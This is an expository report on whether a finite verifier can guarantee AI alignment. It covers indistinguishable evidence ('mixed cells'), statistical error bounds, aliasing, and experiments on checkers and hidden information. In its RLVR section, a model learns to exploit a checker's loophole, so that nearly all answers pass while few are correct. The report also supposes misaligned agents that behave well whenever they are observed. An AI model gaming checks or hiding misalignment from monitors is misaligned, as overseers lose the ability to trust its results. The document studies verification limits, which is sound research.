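# Whether a finite verifier can guarantee perfect AI alignment

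## Verifiers, evidence and aliasing

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it want, including in situations that nobody foresaw. After developers train a system to do this, someone has to judge whether the training worked. They may read a log of the system's actions, score its answers on a benchmark, analyse its code with a program, or use a second AI system to evaluate it. All of these methods rely on evidence, meaning some record or measurement of the system, which usually falls well short of a full account of what the system would do. Verifying alignment means using that evidence to judge whether the system is aligned, and the strongest verdict would be a guarantee that it is aligned in every situation.

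Some ordinary software comes with such a guarantee. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people accept because one can prove that it sorts every admissible list correctly. That is a better reason than a long record of correct results. Whether an AI system could earn the same kind of acceptance depends on whether an aligned and a misaligned system can leave the same evidence. If they can, no verdict computed from that evidence is right about both. Several authors tried in 2026 to work out exactly when this happens. Much of their work is in single-author preprints, so the theorems deserve checking assumption by assumption. The definitions are simpler, and one invoice is enough to illustrate them.

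### The purchasing agent and its ledger

Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice and either pays or refuses. Its supervisor never sees the invoices. She reads a ledger that shows only the supplier and the amount of each payment. An aligned agent pays genuine invoices and refuses forged ones, while a misaligned agent pays both. One day a single invoice arrives in the name of a paper supplier, for $1,200. That leaves four possibilities:

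| What is actually the case | What the agent does | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned agent, genuine invoice | Pays | Paper supplier, $1,200 |
| Aligned agent, forged invoice | Refuses | Nothing |
| Misaligned agent, genuine invoice | Pays | Paper supplier, $1,200 |
| Misaligned agent, forged invoice | Pays | Paper supplier, $1,200 |

An alignment property is the stated condition that a system must meet in every situation to count as aligned. Here, the condition is that the agent pays every genuine invoice and refuses every forged one. Perfect alignment means meeting that condition in every situation that can arise, so an agent that would pay one particular forgery, once in ten years, is not perfectly aligned. The agent in the third row has done nothing wrong yet, but it is misaligned because it would pay a forgery.

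A verifier is any procedure, human or machine, that takes evidence about a system and either certifies the system or withholds certification. The supervisor is a verifier. The evidence map is the function from what is actually the case to the evidence the verifier receives. In the table, it maps each entry in the first column to the entry in the third. If *E* is this map, then *E(w)* is the evidence that case *w* produces.

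All the cases that look the same to a given observer form a cell. The cell of *w* is the set of every case *w′* with *E(w′) = E(w)*. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes these cells as a grid over everything an observer might meet. The observer can see which square a thing falls into, but nothing finer. The cells may have any shape, and two observers' grids need not nest. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a paper about teams of AI agents, calls the same set a "fiber", a term from mathematics. The supervisor's ledger sorts the four cases into two cells. One holds only the aligned agent that refused a forgery, and the other holds the remaining three cases. The second is a mixed cell, meaning it contains both an aligned and a misaligned case.

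Aliasing means that two different cases give the same evidence or the same internal representation. It is a problem only in mixed cells, which contain both acceptable and unacceptable cases. Two genuine invoices for the same amount, one from Monday and one from Thursday, also leave identical entries, but the supervisor loses nothing by confusing them.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete if it certifies every aligned one. A supervisor can easily achieve completeness alone by certifying every agent, or soundness alone by certifying none, though certifying none is useless. She can do slightly better by certifying the agent only when she knows an invoice arrived and the ledger is empty. This rule is sound because the misaligned agent pays every invoice, but it is not complete because it withholds certification from an aligned agent that has just paid a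 genuine one. She needs to know that an invoice arrived because a misaligned agent also leaves the ledger empty when there is nothing to pay.

Heng applies similar terms to the software that approves or blocks an agent's individual actions. A "safe" validator never accepts an invalid action, a "complete" one accepts every valid action, and an "exact" one does both. The difference between judging actions and judging agents matters when comparing results, because a verdict on one payment establishes much less than a verdict on the agent that made it.

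### Where the word comes from

"Aliasing" began as a term in signal processing. Yilmaz's *Frequency aliasing* gives the example of a wave of 75 cycles per second sampled every 8 milliseconds, or 125 times a second. Sampling at that rate can represent frequencies only up to 62.5 cycles per second, half the sampling rate. The 75-cycle wave is above that limit, and its samples are identical to those of a suitable 50-cycle wave, so the samples alone can't show which wave produced them. MathWorld's *Aliasing* gives two remedies, sampling faster and filtering out the high frequencies first, and both have to be in place before the samples are taken. The term was in use by 1949. According to Brillinger's *John W. Tukey's Work on Time Series and Spectrum Analysis* (2002), a memorandum written that year by the statistician John Tukey and Richard Hamming discusses aliasing and includes the now classic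 diagram of it.

The term "aliasing" reached artificial intelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied a program that stacked toy blocks and registered only the few blocks that its two movable markers picked out, so different arrangements of blocks could produce the same internal state. They called this "perceptual aliasing", a phrase they had already used in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990). They also applied it to the reverse case, in which one arrangement produces several internal states depending on where the markers sit. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, narrows the term to situations that look identical and require different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forward and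 has to decide whether to back up. The right answer depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, so the robot has what this report calls a mixed cell.

### Three places where aliasing occurs

The purchasing example hides more than one kind of confusion, and a remedy for one can leave the others as they were.

Two systems may give the same evidence. For example, in a month when only genuine invoices arrive, the aligned and the misaligned agent produce the same ledger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines this relation for systems whose output involves chance, as a language model's usually does. Two hypotheses about a system's alignment are "behaviorally equivalent" under an evaluation if they assign the same probability to every dataset the evaluation could produce. Repeating the evaluation can't distinguish them, because each possible result is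 as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The definition doesn't restrict what the systems do outside the evaluation, so they may differ there to any degree.

Two situations may also look alike to the verifier while the system stays the same. If the misaligned agent pays a genuine invoice on Monday and a forged one on Tuesday, the supervisor reads the same entry both times. Computer scientists who monitor running programs often face this problem. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe each moment of a program's run by the set of statements true at that moment. Each observer has access to only some of these statements, so different runs can look the same to one observer and different to another. Heng gives an example in which three teams change a shared setting, undo the change and change it again. If the last event is hidden, three different histories produce the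 same log, but each leaves the setting at a different value.

Finally, two situations may look alike to the system itself. Suppose the purchasing agent also receives only the supplier and the amount, because a clerk types them in from paper. It then cannot treat the forgery and the genuine invoice differently, however it was trained. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies the same problem in systems that predict how software will respond to a click. One screen can stand for different hidden states of the program, so the same click can have different results.

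A system may fail to distinguish situations because it never received the necessary evidence or because it lost that evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an observation can be accurate and still insufficient to identify the situation. But a system can also receive what it needs and then merge the situations internally, because it compresses away the critical feature or fails to connect it with what came earlier. For example, an agent might scan the whole invoice, including the wrong letterhead, and keep a summary with only the supplier and the amount. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) addresses only this second kind of failure. In its setting, a representation is inadequate when the agent's memory is coarser than the best estimate it could have formed from its full history, so partial observation alone does not make a representation inadequate.

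An extra column in the ledger showing whether each invoice was genuine would let the supervisor tell Monday's payment from Tuesday's. It would not help an agent that never receives that information before it pays. The supervisor also could not use it to tell the two agents apart in a month without forgeries, because every row would read "genuine".

### What is finite about a finite verifier

The claim that no finite verifier can guarantee alignment is ambiguous unless we know what is finite. It could be the number of tests. The supervisor might send the agent fifty trial invoices, or fifty thousand, but not every possible invoice. Santos-Grueiro defines an evaluation as something that can reach only a finite set of interactions. Agarwal illustrates this limit with a toy classifier that has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for any input above θ and 0 for the rest.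 Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a set of tests with no inputs in that range cannot distinguish them.

A verifier can also be limited by time. It may have all the relevant evidence, such as the agent's complete code, and still be unable to work out what follows from it before a decision is due. Agarwal requires a verifier to finish within a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system, a common standard for calling a computation feasible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two limits, one for the inputs on which the verifier sees the system's behaviour and another for the time allowed.

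Agarwal derives a limit on tests from a limit on time, because a procedure that stops after a million steps can have run at most a million tests. The reverse does not hold, since a verifier with unlimited computing power still gets no information about the strip if none of its tests lands there. The argument counts tests, so it assumes that the verifier has only query access, meaning that it can give the system inputs and read its outputs but do nothing else. Agarwal's definition of a verification procedure is wider and takes the system itself as input. A verifier that could read θ directly from the toy classifier would need no tests.

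A verifier's memory must also preserve the distinctions its verdict depends on. Heng describes a team of AI agents with a budget of 20 command runs and a supervising program that stores only whether any runs remain. The program can't distinguish 10 remaining runs from one, so it can safely approve only one run at a time. More computing time would not help, because the program no longer has the count. Storing the exact number of remaining runs, from 0 to 20, would solve the problem and takes only five bits. Neural networks face the same limit on a larger scale because they have finite room for the features they represent. Mahran notes that features a network drops from a representation become indistinguishable there unless some other route carries them.

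### Perfect, good enough, and intended

Formal work often replaces perfect alignment with alignment within a stated tolerance. Agarwal scores each system from 0 to 1 and counts it as aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerance. For the toy classifier, the score is the share of inputs that it answers with 1, and δ is 0.05. The classifier with θ = 0.04 scores 0.96 and passes, and the one with θ = 0.06 scores 0.94 and fails. These are the same two classifiers that differ only in a narrow strip, so the tolerance changes the cutoff for alignment but still leaves two nearly identical systems on opposite sides of it. Heng reports the corresponding result for single actions, where the condition for always choosing well keeps its form when "within ε of optimal" replaces "valid".

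This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because a looser standard makes more actions acceptable, so situations that look alike are more likely to share an acceptable action. Mistaking a score of 0.94 for 0.96 is also a small error, at least if the score measures what people care about. The share of inputs handled correctly may not measure that. For example, an agent that wrongly pays one invoice in a thousand scores well, but the company will still want to know which invoice it paid wrongly.

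Setting the tolerance to zero still does not quite guarantee perfect alignment. The toy classifier with θ = 0 answers 1 to every input except 0, where it answers 0 although perfect alignment requires 1. It still scores 1 because a single point has zero length.

A verifier can check only the condition that someone has stated, which may differ from what they meant. Suppose the company's actual rule is to pay any invoice in the name of an approved supplier, up to the limit in that supplier's contract. A competent forger will produce an invoice that satisfies this rule, and an agent that pays it will have met its written specification while doing something nobody at the company intended. With a fuller ledger, the supervisor could catch every breach of the rule, but it still wouldn't catch this payment, because the payment breaks no rule. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026)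 makes the same point about training in general, arguing that preference data and written principles shift the alignment problem to the specification itself.

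## Why a verifier cannot certify what its evidence does not separate

The supervisor in the purchasing example has a sound rule and a complete rule, but no rule that is both. A cleverer supervisor could not find one either, because one of the ledger's two cells is mixed. In general, a sound and complete verifier exists exactly when no cell is mixed.

To prove it, let *V(e)* be the verdict a verifier gives on evidence *e*, and suppose some cell is mixed, so that it contains an aligned case *w* and a misaligned case *w′* with *E(w) = E(w′) = e*. The verifier receives *e* in both cases, so it gives the same verdict. If *V(e)* is "certify", the verifier certifies the misaligned system in *w′* and is not sound. If *V(e)* is "withhold", the verifier does not certify the aligned system in *w* and is not complete.

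Now suppose that no cell is mixed, so each one holds only aligned cases or only misaligned cases. Let *V* certify whenever the evidence belongs to an all-aligned cell, and withhold certification otherwise. This rule certifies every aligned system and no misaligned one. The argument shows only that such a rule exists, and finding it and working out which cell the evidence belongs to may take more computing power than anyone has.

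A guarantee about one particular system needs only soundness. A sound verifier can certify on evidence *e* only if every case that could have produced *e* is aligned. The best sound rule certifies whenever the evidence meets this condition and withholds certification otherwise. The supervisor's best sound rule is therefore the one she uses, which is to certify only if the ledger is empty after an invoice has arrived.

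If even one cell is mixed, no verifier can be right about every system, but a verifier can still be right about every system outside that cell. For example, if a million ledgers are possible and only one could have come from either agent, a verifier can be right about the other 999,999.

### From evidence to verdict

The proof works because the verifier's only information is *e*. Mahran isolates this step as Lemma 4 in a single-author preprint of October 2026 on his partition theory. In his model, an agent, which may be a person, a language model or a monitor, has a perception map *P* that turns each input *s* into a percept. The percept corresponds to the evidence, and *P* to the evidence map. The lemma states that anything an agent computes from its percepts is constant on the cells of its partition. That is, if *f(s) = g(P(s))* for some function *g*, and *s* and *s′* lie in the same cell,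 then *f(s) = f(s′)*. This holds because two inputs in the same cell have the same percept, so *g* gives the same result for both.

Mahran's example is a judge that grades worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so it partitions the solutions into ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution. If the judge has to certify the reasoning, all ten cells are mixed, and a longer rubric that still covers only the final answer cannot separate the two solutions in a cell.

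The lemma is close to a tautology, and Mahran describes the tools behind it as standard. David Blackwell ranked statistical experiments in 1953 by how much they reveal. Any application of the lemma does require checking the axiom that precedes it. Under this axiom, an agent's behaviour depends on the input only through its percept. Mahran interprets "percept" broadly enough to make this plausible. It covers every route from input to reply, including copying the input word for word or looking it up in a fixed index, and a random seed counts as part of the input. The axiom excludes agents that carry memories from one test to the next. The mixed-cell result still applies to a verifier that keeps notes, because one can treat its notes and latest observation together as one piece of evidence.

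### When chance plays a part

Evidence about AI systems usually involves chance, and a verifier may also decide at random. Let α be the probability that it certifies the misaligned system and β the probability that it refuses the aligned one. Suppose the two systems give identical evidence, and the verifier certifies on that evidence with probability *p*. Then α = *p* and β = 1 − *p*, so the two error rates sum to 1 whatever *p* is. The supervisor can trade one error for the other by tossing a coin, but she can't reduce the total. The sum is still 1 if the evidence varies from month to month, as long as both systems produce each possible ledger with the same probability.

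If the probabilities differ, the total can fall, and the total variation distance (TV) determines by how much. *Rates of convergence for robust geometric inference* (2015) defines TV as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that a verifier can tell apart without error. Let the aligned system produce evidence with distribution *P* and the misaligned one with distribution *Q*, and let *C* be the set of evidence on which the verifier certifies. Then α = *Q(C)* and β = 1 − *P(C)*, so:

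α + β = 1 − [*P(C)* − *Q(C)*] ≥ 1 − TV

The inequality holds because the bracket is the difference between one event's two probabilities, which can't exceed the largest such difference. A randomized verifier averages over several sets like *C*, so the same bound applies to it. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) uses the result's usual name, Le Cam's inequality, and calls this simplest version the two-point argument. The best test between two hypotheses reaches the bound exactly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes that test, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects the lemma to Le Cam's inequality.

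For example, suppose suppliers dispute a payment in 10% of months under the aligned agent and in 30% of months under the misaligned one, and the supervisor learns only whether there was a dispute that month. The TV is 0.2, so her error rates must sum to at least 0.8. If she certifies the agent after a month without a dispute, she refuses the aligned agent 10% of the time and certifies the misaligned one 70% of the time, for a total of exactly 0.8. If she wants to certify the misaligned agent at most 5% of the time, Le Cam's bound implies that she must refuse the aligned one at least 75% of the time. With this evidence she has to refuse it about 94% of the time, because the bound limits only the sum of the error rates, and some ways of splitting that sum are not achievable.

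Repeating a test independently helps when the total variation distance (TV) is above zero. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses Le Cam's inequality to study how well an outsider can detect that a company has changed the language model behind its service. In the simplest case, the unchanged model picks one of two words with equal probability, and the changed model always picks the first. After *n* samples, there is a 1/2ⁿ chance that the unchanged model has produced only the first word, so the rates of false alarms and missed changes must sum to at least 1/2ⁿ. Ten samples reduce that minimum to about 0.1%. If the two models gave identical evidence, the minimum would stay at 100% after any number of samples.

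Error rates that sum to 1 don't mean that a verifier is wrong half the time. If nine agents in ten are aligned, a supervisor who certifies them all is right about 90% of them. But she was already entitled to that 90% before she opened the ledger. By Bayes' rule, if both agents produce her evidence with the same probability *q*, the probability that the agent is aligned is:

0.9*q* / (0.9*q* + 0.1*q*) = 0.9

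Identical evidence cancels out, so it leaves the probability unchanged. The dispute record is slightly more informative. A month without a dispute raises the probability from 90% to about 92%, and a month with one lowers it to 75%. A system certified on identical evidence may deserve a great deal of trust, but for reasons other than that evidence.

Engineers face the same trade-off when they put a safety gate between an AI controller and a machine. In a draft preprint, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider two physical states that call for different safe decisions but look nearly alike to the gate. They prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1, where α is the risk that the gate's list of approved actions contains an unsafe one, 1 − β is the usefulness required of the gate, and δ is an upper limit on the TV between what the gate observes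 in the two states. When δ is zero under every way of probing the machine, the gate can't be both highly reliable and highly useful, however much it observes. Wan and colleagues don't claim to be the first to show the qualitative version of that case. Control theorists already had the condition that situations a supervisor can't distinguish must not require conflicting decisions.

### Two answer keys for one training record

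A verifier can have a complete training log and still face a mixed cell. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a program to check each answer and reward the model when the answer passes. This program, the checker, may compare the answer with a known solution or run submitted code against tests. It can also pass a wrong answer, such as code that works on the tests and fails on everything else. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* whether a monitor could identify these accepted errors from the training log.

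The record is assumed to contain every prompt, answer and reward so far, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Its only information about correctness is the checker's rewards. Also by assumption, the checker never rejects a correct answer, so only the answers it accepts are in doubt. An assignment of correctness is a complete answer key that marks every answer right or wrong, and marks wrong every answer the checker rejects.

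Proposition 4.2 concerns a model that, under at least one such key, has some chance of giving correct answers and some chance of giving accepted errors. For any monitor that reads only the record and any accepted answer, there is a key under which the monitor mislabels that answer with probability at least one half.

The proof constructs two keys. Let *R* be 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and let *c₁* be a key under which the model gives both correct answers and accepted errors. Define the second key as *c₂* = *R* − *c₁*. Both keys mark every rejected answer wrong, but *c₂* reverses *c₁*'s mark on every accepted answer.

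Suppose the same training run takes place under each key, with the same random choices. Both runs start with the same model, draw the same prompt and get the same answer. The checker gives the same reward because its output does not depend on the key, so the model changes in the same way. This repeats at every step, so the two records are identical. A deterministic monitor must therefore give the chosen answer the same label in both runs, and one of those labels is wrong. A randomized monitor's error probabilities under the two keys sum to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Adding the information that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help, since that is true under both keys.

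Suppose a prompt asks for a program that doubles any number, and the checker tests it on 2 and 3. One submission multiplies its input by two. Another stores only the answers for 2 and 3, so it fails on every other number. Both pass the checker. One key marks the first program right and the second wrong, and the opposite key does the reverse. The opposite key is absurd to anyone who has read the prompt, but the proposition still allows it, because it requires a monitor to succeed under every key that agrees with the checker about rejected answers. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument no longer applies if knowledge of the task excludes one of the two keys, but further records from the same checker can't exclude either.

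In their experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Someone who saw only the rewards would have thought the training had almost completely succeeded. The researchers had planted the loophole and trained the model on examples of exploiting it before reinforcement learning began, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

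The researchers then added audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. When they audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct. Auditing about a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. An audit is new evidence because it rules out every key that mislabels that answer, but it leaves open the keys that disagree only about unaudited answers. The high score from partial auditing is therefore evidence that the correction spread to other answers in this task, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular unaudited answer is right.

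### Do the premises hold?

The mixed-cell result assumes that the verdict depends only on the evidence. A supervisor may also use experience and intuition, but if these are the same whichever agent she faces, they can't make her verdicts differ between agents. Anything she knows about only one agent, such as a colleague's warning, is evidence and belongs in the evidence map. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because she asks both agents the same first question, and if their answers match, she asks them the same second question, and so on. Heng proves a version of his impossibility theorem for such adaptive questioning.

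An easier mistake to make is misjudging whether the evidence is identical. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* points out that aliasing inside an agent's representation need not make the resulting evidence similar. For example, suppliers may complain about an agent that can't distinguish forged from genuine invoices, and the supervisor may have access to those complaints. To apply the result, one has to compare the evidence that reaches the verifier, because finding that the system confuses two situations internally isn't enough.

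The result also needs both systems in the cell to be possible. Many people will find the misaligned twin contrived, since there seems to be no reason to build an agent that behaves perfectly on every visible occasion and pays a forgery on some other one. For a guarantee, it doesn't matter how strange the twin is as long as it could exist. The theorem doesn't show that it could, so the evidence has to come from how people build such systems. The RLVR experiment offers one relevant fact. Training that rewards whatever passes a check gives the same reward to a model that does the task and one that only satisfies the check, so the second can arise without anyone designing it. This makes the twin a reasonable worry for systems trained against an imperfect check, though not for every AI system.

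A better objection is that we often know how a system came about, and this knowledge can rule out the twin. A training history is additional evidence, and adding it to the evidence map can split cells but never merge them. If the supervisor knows that the purchasing agent was built in a way that could not produce one that pays forgeries, she no longer has a mixed cell, even though her ledger hasn't changed. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* covers the extreme case, in which certification is possible because only one model is under consideration and the verifier knows which one it is.

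But the knowledge has to rule out the twin, and what people know about training usually only makes the twin less likely. If one in ten agents trained the same way turns out to be misaligned, the training history lets the supervisor be 90% confident that her agent is aligned, and the ledger doesn't change that. Someone also had to estimate the one-in-ten rate from evidence, and that evidence could have mixed cells too. Even a long training record may not settle the point in doubt. The record in the RLVR proof contains the model's parameters at every stage, but it doesn't settle which of the model's accepted answers are right, because that depends on the task and not on the model.

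A verifier could learn much more from the parameters if someone had also stated the alignment property completely. Together with the code that runs the model and any random seed, the parameters determine what the system does with every input. Two systems that share all of these can't differ in alignment, so no cell is mixed. The verifier then has to work out what the system would do in every situation, and more computing power could help considerably.

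More computation doesn't help when the cell is mixed. Heng allows the decision-maker in his theorems any amount of internal computation and randomness, and he says the theorems are about missing information, not limited intelligence. The proof at the start of this section likewise puts no limit on how long *V* may take. A very intelligent supervisor might think to ask for a better record, such as the invoices themselves, but the information in the invoices, not the supervisor's intelligence, would separate the cases.

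Finally, the result concerns verifiers that are both sound and complete, and in practice people can often give up one of these. Giving up completeness means refusing some aligned systems, and how much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. In the design that Wan and colleagues study, control passes to a separately certified fallback when an action is rejected, so the machine stays safe but loses some performance. A company whose supervisor refuses an agent can go back to having a clerk pay the invoices. But if every record that an aligned agent could leave might also have come from a misaligned one, a sound verifier never certifies any agent, and the company can't use the one it bought.

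A verifier that gives up soundness can still be a complete filter. It rejects a system only when the evidence proves misalignment, for instance when a supplier shows that the agent paid a forged invoice. This catches some misaligned systems without rejecting any aligned one. The filter is useful, but passing it doesn't guarantee alignment, because a misaligned system also passes if nobody has proved it misaligned.

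### Aliasing that does no harm

Aliasing does not affect the verdict outside mixed cells, whether the verdict is on a single invoice or a whole system. Two aligned purchasing agents might differ only in whether they read invoices from the top or the bottom, and so leave the same ledger. If every other agent that could have left that ledger is also aligned, the supervisor can safely certify whichever one she has.

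Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis about a system as verifiable only if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution of evidence. By that standard, neither of the two agents is verifiable, even though the company doesn't need to tell them apart. The standard suits someone who wants to know exactly which system they have, but it is stricter than certifying alignment requires. Failing to meet it doesn't by itself show that a cell is mixed.

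If an aligned and a misaligned system give a verifier the same evidence, its error can also be small when it estimates a score instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that if two contexts share a summary, any single prediction of an action's effect from that summary must miss at least one of the true effects by at least half the distance between them. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so the bound also applies to alignment scores. If two agents with the same ledger handle 99.0% and 98.6% of invoices correctly, an estimate of 98.8% is off by only 0.2 percentage points for each. If the true figures are 99% and 59%, every estimate is off by at least 20 points for one of them.

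That limit applies to the worst case. According to the same paper, rare aliasing need not make the average error large. If the supervisor's estimate is 20 points off in one case out of 10,000 and exact in the rest, her average error is 0.002 points. A company that budgets for a small loss to fraud can accept that, but one that can't afford to pay even a single forged invoice has to worry about the rare case.

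## When the system itself cannot tell the cases apart

So far the purchasing agent has had more information than its supervisor, because it read each invoice and she read only a ledger. It loses that advantage if it works from a clerk's form that gives only the supplier and the amount. Whatever its aims, it then cannot tell a genuine $1,200 invoice from a forged one in the same supplier's name. If it pays both, it pays a forgery, and if it refuses both, a real supplier goes unpaid.

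A verifier that reads the agent's representation can't distinguish cases that the agent represents identically. If the supervisor searches the agent's whole memory, she finds two identical entries and two identical payments, with nothing to show that one was a mistake. If she knows how the clerk's form works, she can infer that forgeries will get through, but she can't tell which payments were errors until she sees the invoices.

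### When one action suits every case

Merging two situations does harm only if they call for different actions. Heng states this condition exactly in his Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. Let *O(x)* be what a system observes in situation *x*, and let *C(x)* be the set of actions that are valid there. A policy π picks one action for each observation, and it is always valid if π(*O(x)*) belongs to *C(x)* in every situation. According to the theorem, an always-valid policy exists exactly when all situations that produce the same observation share at least one valid action.

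To prove this, first suppose that an always-valid policy exists. For any observation *y*, it picks the same action, π(*y*), in every situation that produces *y*. That action is valid in all of them, so they share a valid action. Conversely, suppose that the situations in each cell share a valid action. A policy that picks one such action for each observation then acts validly in every situation.

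Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea is old and claims as new only the exact condition for valid action and its consequences for teams, randomness and tools. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes someone has already settled which actions are valid in each situation.

The mixed-cell result for verifiers is a special case in which the two actions are certifying and withholding. If the verifier must be both sound and complete, no single action is valid for every case in a mixed cell, but if it only has to be sound, withholding is valid for all of them.

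### Asking a human

The purchasing agent can escape the impossibility in the same way if it has a cautious option. Suppose the company allows it to ask a human to decide on any invoice. Paying and asking are then valid for a genuine invoice, and refusing and asking are valid for a forged one. Asking is valid in both cases, so an agent that always asks is perfectly aligned even though it can't distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one. Heng himself notes that aliasing creates no impossibility if some conservative action is valid in all the situations that look alike.

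Whether the exception applies depends on how the alignment property is written. The original condition requires the agent to pay every genuine invoice and refuse every forged one, so an agent that always asks would fail it. The company has to add asking as an option and accept that a human must look at every such entry, including all the genuine ones.

Asking also has to be acceptable in every case. If a genuine invoice is due today and nobody can answer until Monday, asking means paying late, and there may no longer be an action that is valid for both a genuine invoice and a forged one. The human also needs better information than the agent had. If she works from the same clerk's form, the agent has met its alignment property by asking her, but the company may still pay the forgery.

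### How well a system can guess

When no action is valid in all the look-alike situations, the system can still guess. Heng proves that if *k* situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, then however the system randomizes, its chance of acting validly is at most 1/*k* in at least one of them.

The system observes the same thing in all *k* situations, so it picks each action with the same probability in all of them. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that it picks an action valid in situation *i*. No action is valid in more than one situation, so these probabilities sum to at most 1, and the smallest can't exceed 1/*k*. The system can reach this limit by listing one valid action for each situation and picking from the list at random. With ten such situations, it can guarantee at most a 10% chance of picking a valid action.

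This limit applies to guarantees, and a system's average accuracy may be much better. If 99 invoices in 100 are genuine, an agent that always pays is right 99% of the time, although it pays every forgery. An agent that decides by tossing a coin has the best possible worst-case accuracy, but it is right only half the time.

Guessing works better when the sets of valid actions overlap. Suppose the agent must send each invoice to one of three managers for approval, and one of them secretly owns a share of the supplier. Any fixed choice of manager is wrong in one of the three possible situations. If the agent picks a manager at random, it avoids the conflicted one with probability 2/3 in every situation. Heng shows how to calculate the best achievable probability for any finite set of actions and any finite set of situations the agent cannot tell apart. It reaches 100% only when some action is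 valid in all of those situations.

Adding more agents doesn't help if they only talk among themselves. The first message depends only on what its sender observed, and each later message depends only on its sender's observation and the earlier messages. The whole conversation therefore depends only on what the team observed at the start, plus any random choices its members make. Ten purchasing agents that have read only the clerk's form can't learn whether the invoice was forged, however long they debate the entry.

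### An experiment with a hidden event

In Study I, Heng tested these claims on a language model, gpt-6-sol. Each task was a 60-event version of his log of three teams changing a shared setting, and the model had to name the version currently in force. Heng prepared 40 tasks in two forms, one that showed the last event and one that hid it. With the event hidden, the prompt was the same for all three possible endings, so a model guessing among them would be right a third of the time on average.

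He then gave the model various kinds of help:

| Help given to the model | Correct, last event visible | Correct, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 at each level | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| Separate planner and verifier roles | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Search tool that could not reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
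| Search tool that could read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The majority-vote arm lost one task to a technical error. Guessing would get about 13 of 40 right on average and would score 17 or more about 14% of the time, so even the best of the unsuccessful arms was not significantly above chance.

Those low scores are weak evidence for the theorem, because Heng built the tasks so that the prompt contained no clue to the answer. The controls are more informative. The model scored perfectly when the event was visible, so the tasks were not too hard for it, and a single sentence restored those scores when the event was hidden. The model also stated lower confidence when it lacked the event, between 0.35 and 0.45 instead of 1.0.

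In a companion study, Heng gave 80 new tasks to two models from another company, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when the prompt named the current version. Without that information, random guessing would have got about 27 right, but Opus got between 13 and 21, depending on the arm, and Haiku got between 0 and 6. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event, which was always wrong. A system that fills a gap with a fixed assumption can therefore do much worse than one that guesses at random.

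Study I tests whether a model can choose the right action. It does not test alignment verification, since nobody had to judge whether a model was aligned. The tasks are also artificial, so the scores don't measure how often a fact needed for a decision is hidden in real work.

### Certifying that a representation is good enough

An agent's developers may know that it merges some situations but not whether this matters. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, a single-author preprint of August 2026, examines whether the agent could find out for itself. In the paper, a representation is a fixed function that compresses the agent's history, as the clerk's form reduces an invoice to a supplier and an amount. The representation is adequate in a given environment if the best policy using the compressed history has the same expected loss as the best policy using the full history. This holds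 exactly when, in each cell, all the histories that can occur share a best action, which is Heng's condition with "best" in place of "valid".

The same representation can be adequate in one place and inadequate in another. Suppose two companies use the clerk's form. At the first, nobody gets back money paid to a forger. At the second, the bank refunds every forged payment in full, so paying is the best action whether or not the invoice is genuine. The form is adequate only at the second company. But if nobody tells the agent what its payments ended up costing, its records may look the same at both. The preprint constructs an abstract pair of environments like this and uses Le Cam's two-point argument to prove that if the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand and the records have the same distribution, any rule for certifying adequacy from the records is wrong half the time.

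The main theorem concerns an agent that can pay for evidence. The agent has a finite list of environments it might be in. For each one, it knows whether its representation is adequate, what every action would cost and how likely every observation is. It doesn't know which environment is the real one. In each round it takes an action, such as doing its task, asking a question, buying an audit or waiting, and then receives an observation. It has to stop at some point and report whether its representation is adequate, with a probability of error no greater than δ in any environment on the list. For small δ, the lowest expected cost is approximately:

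*C* × ln(1/δ)

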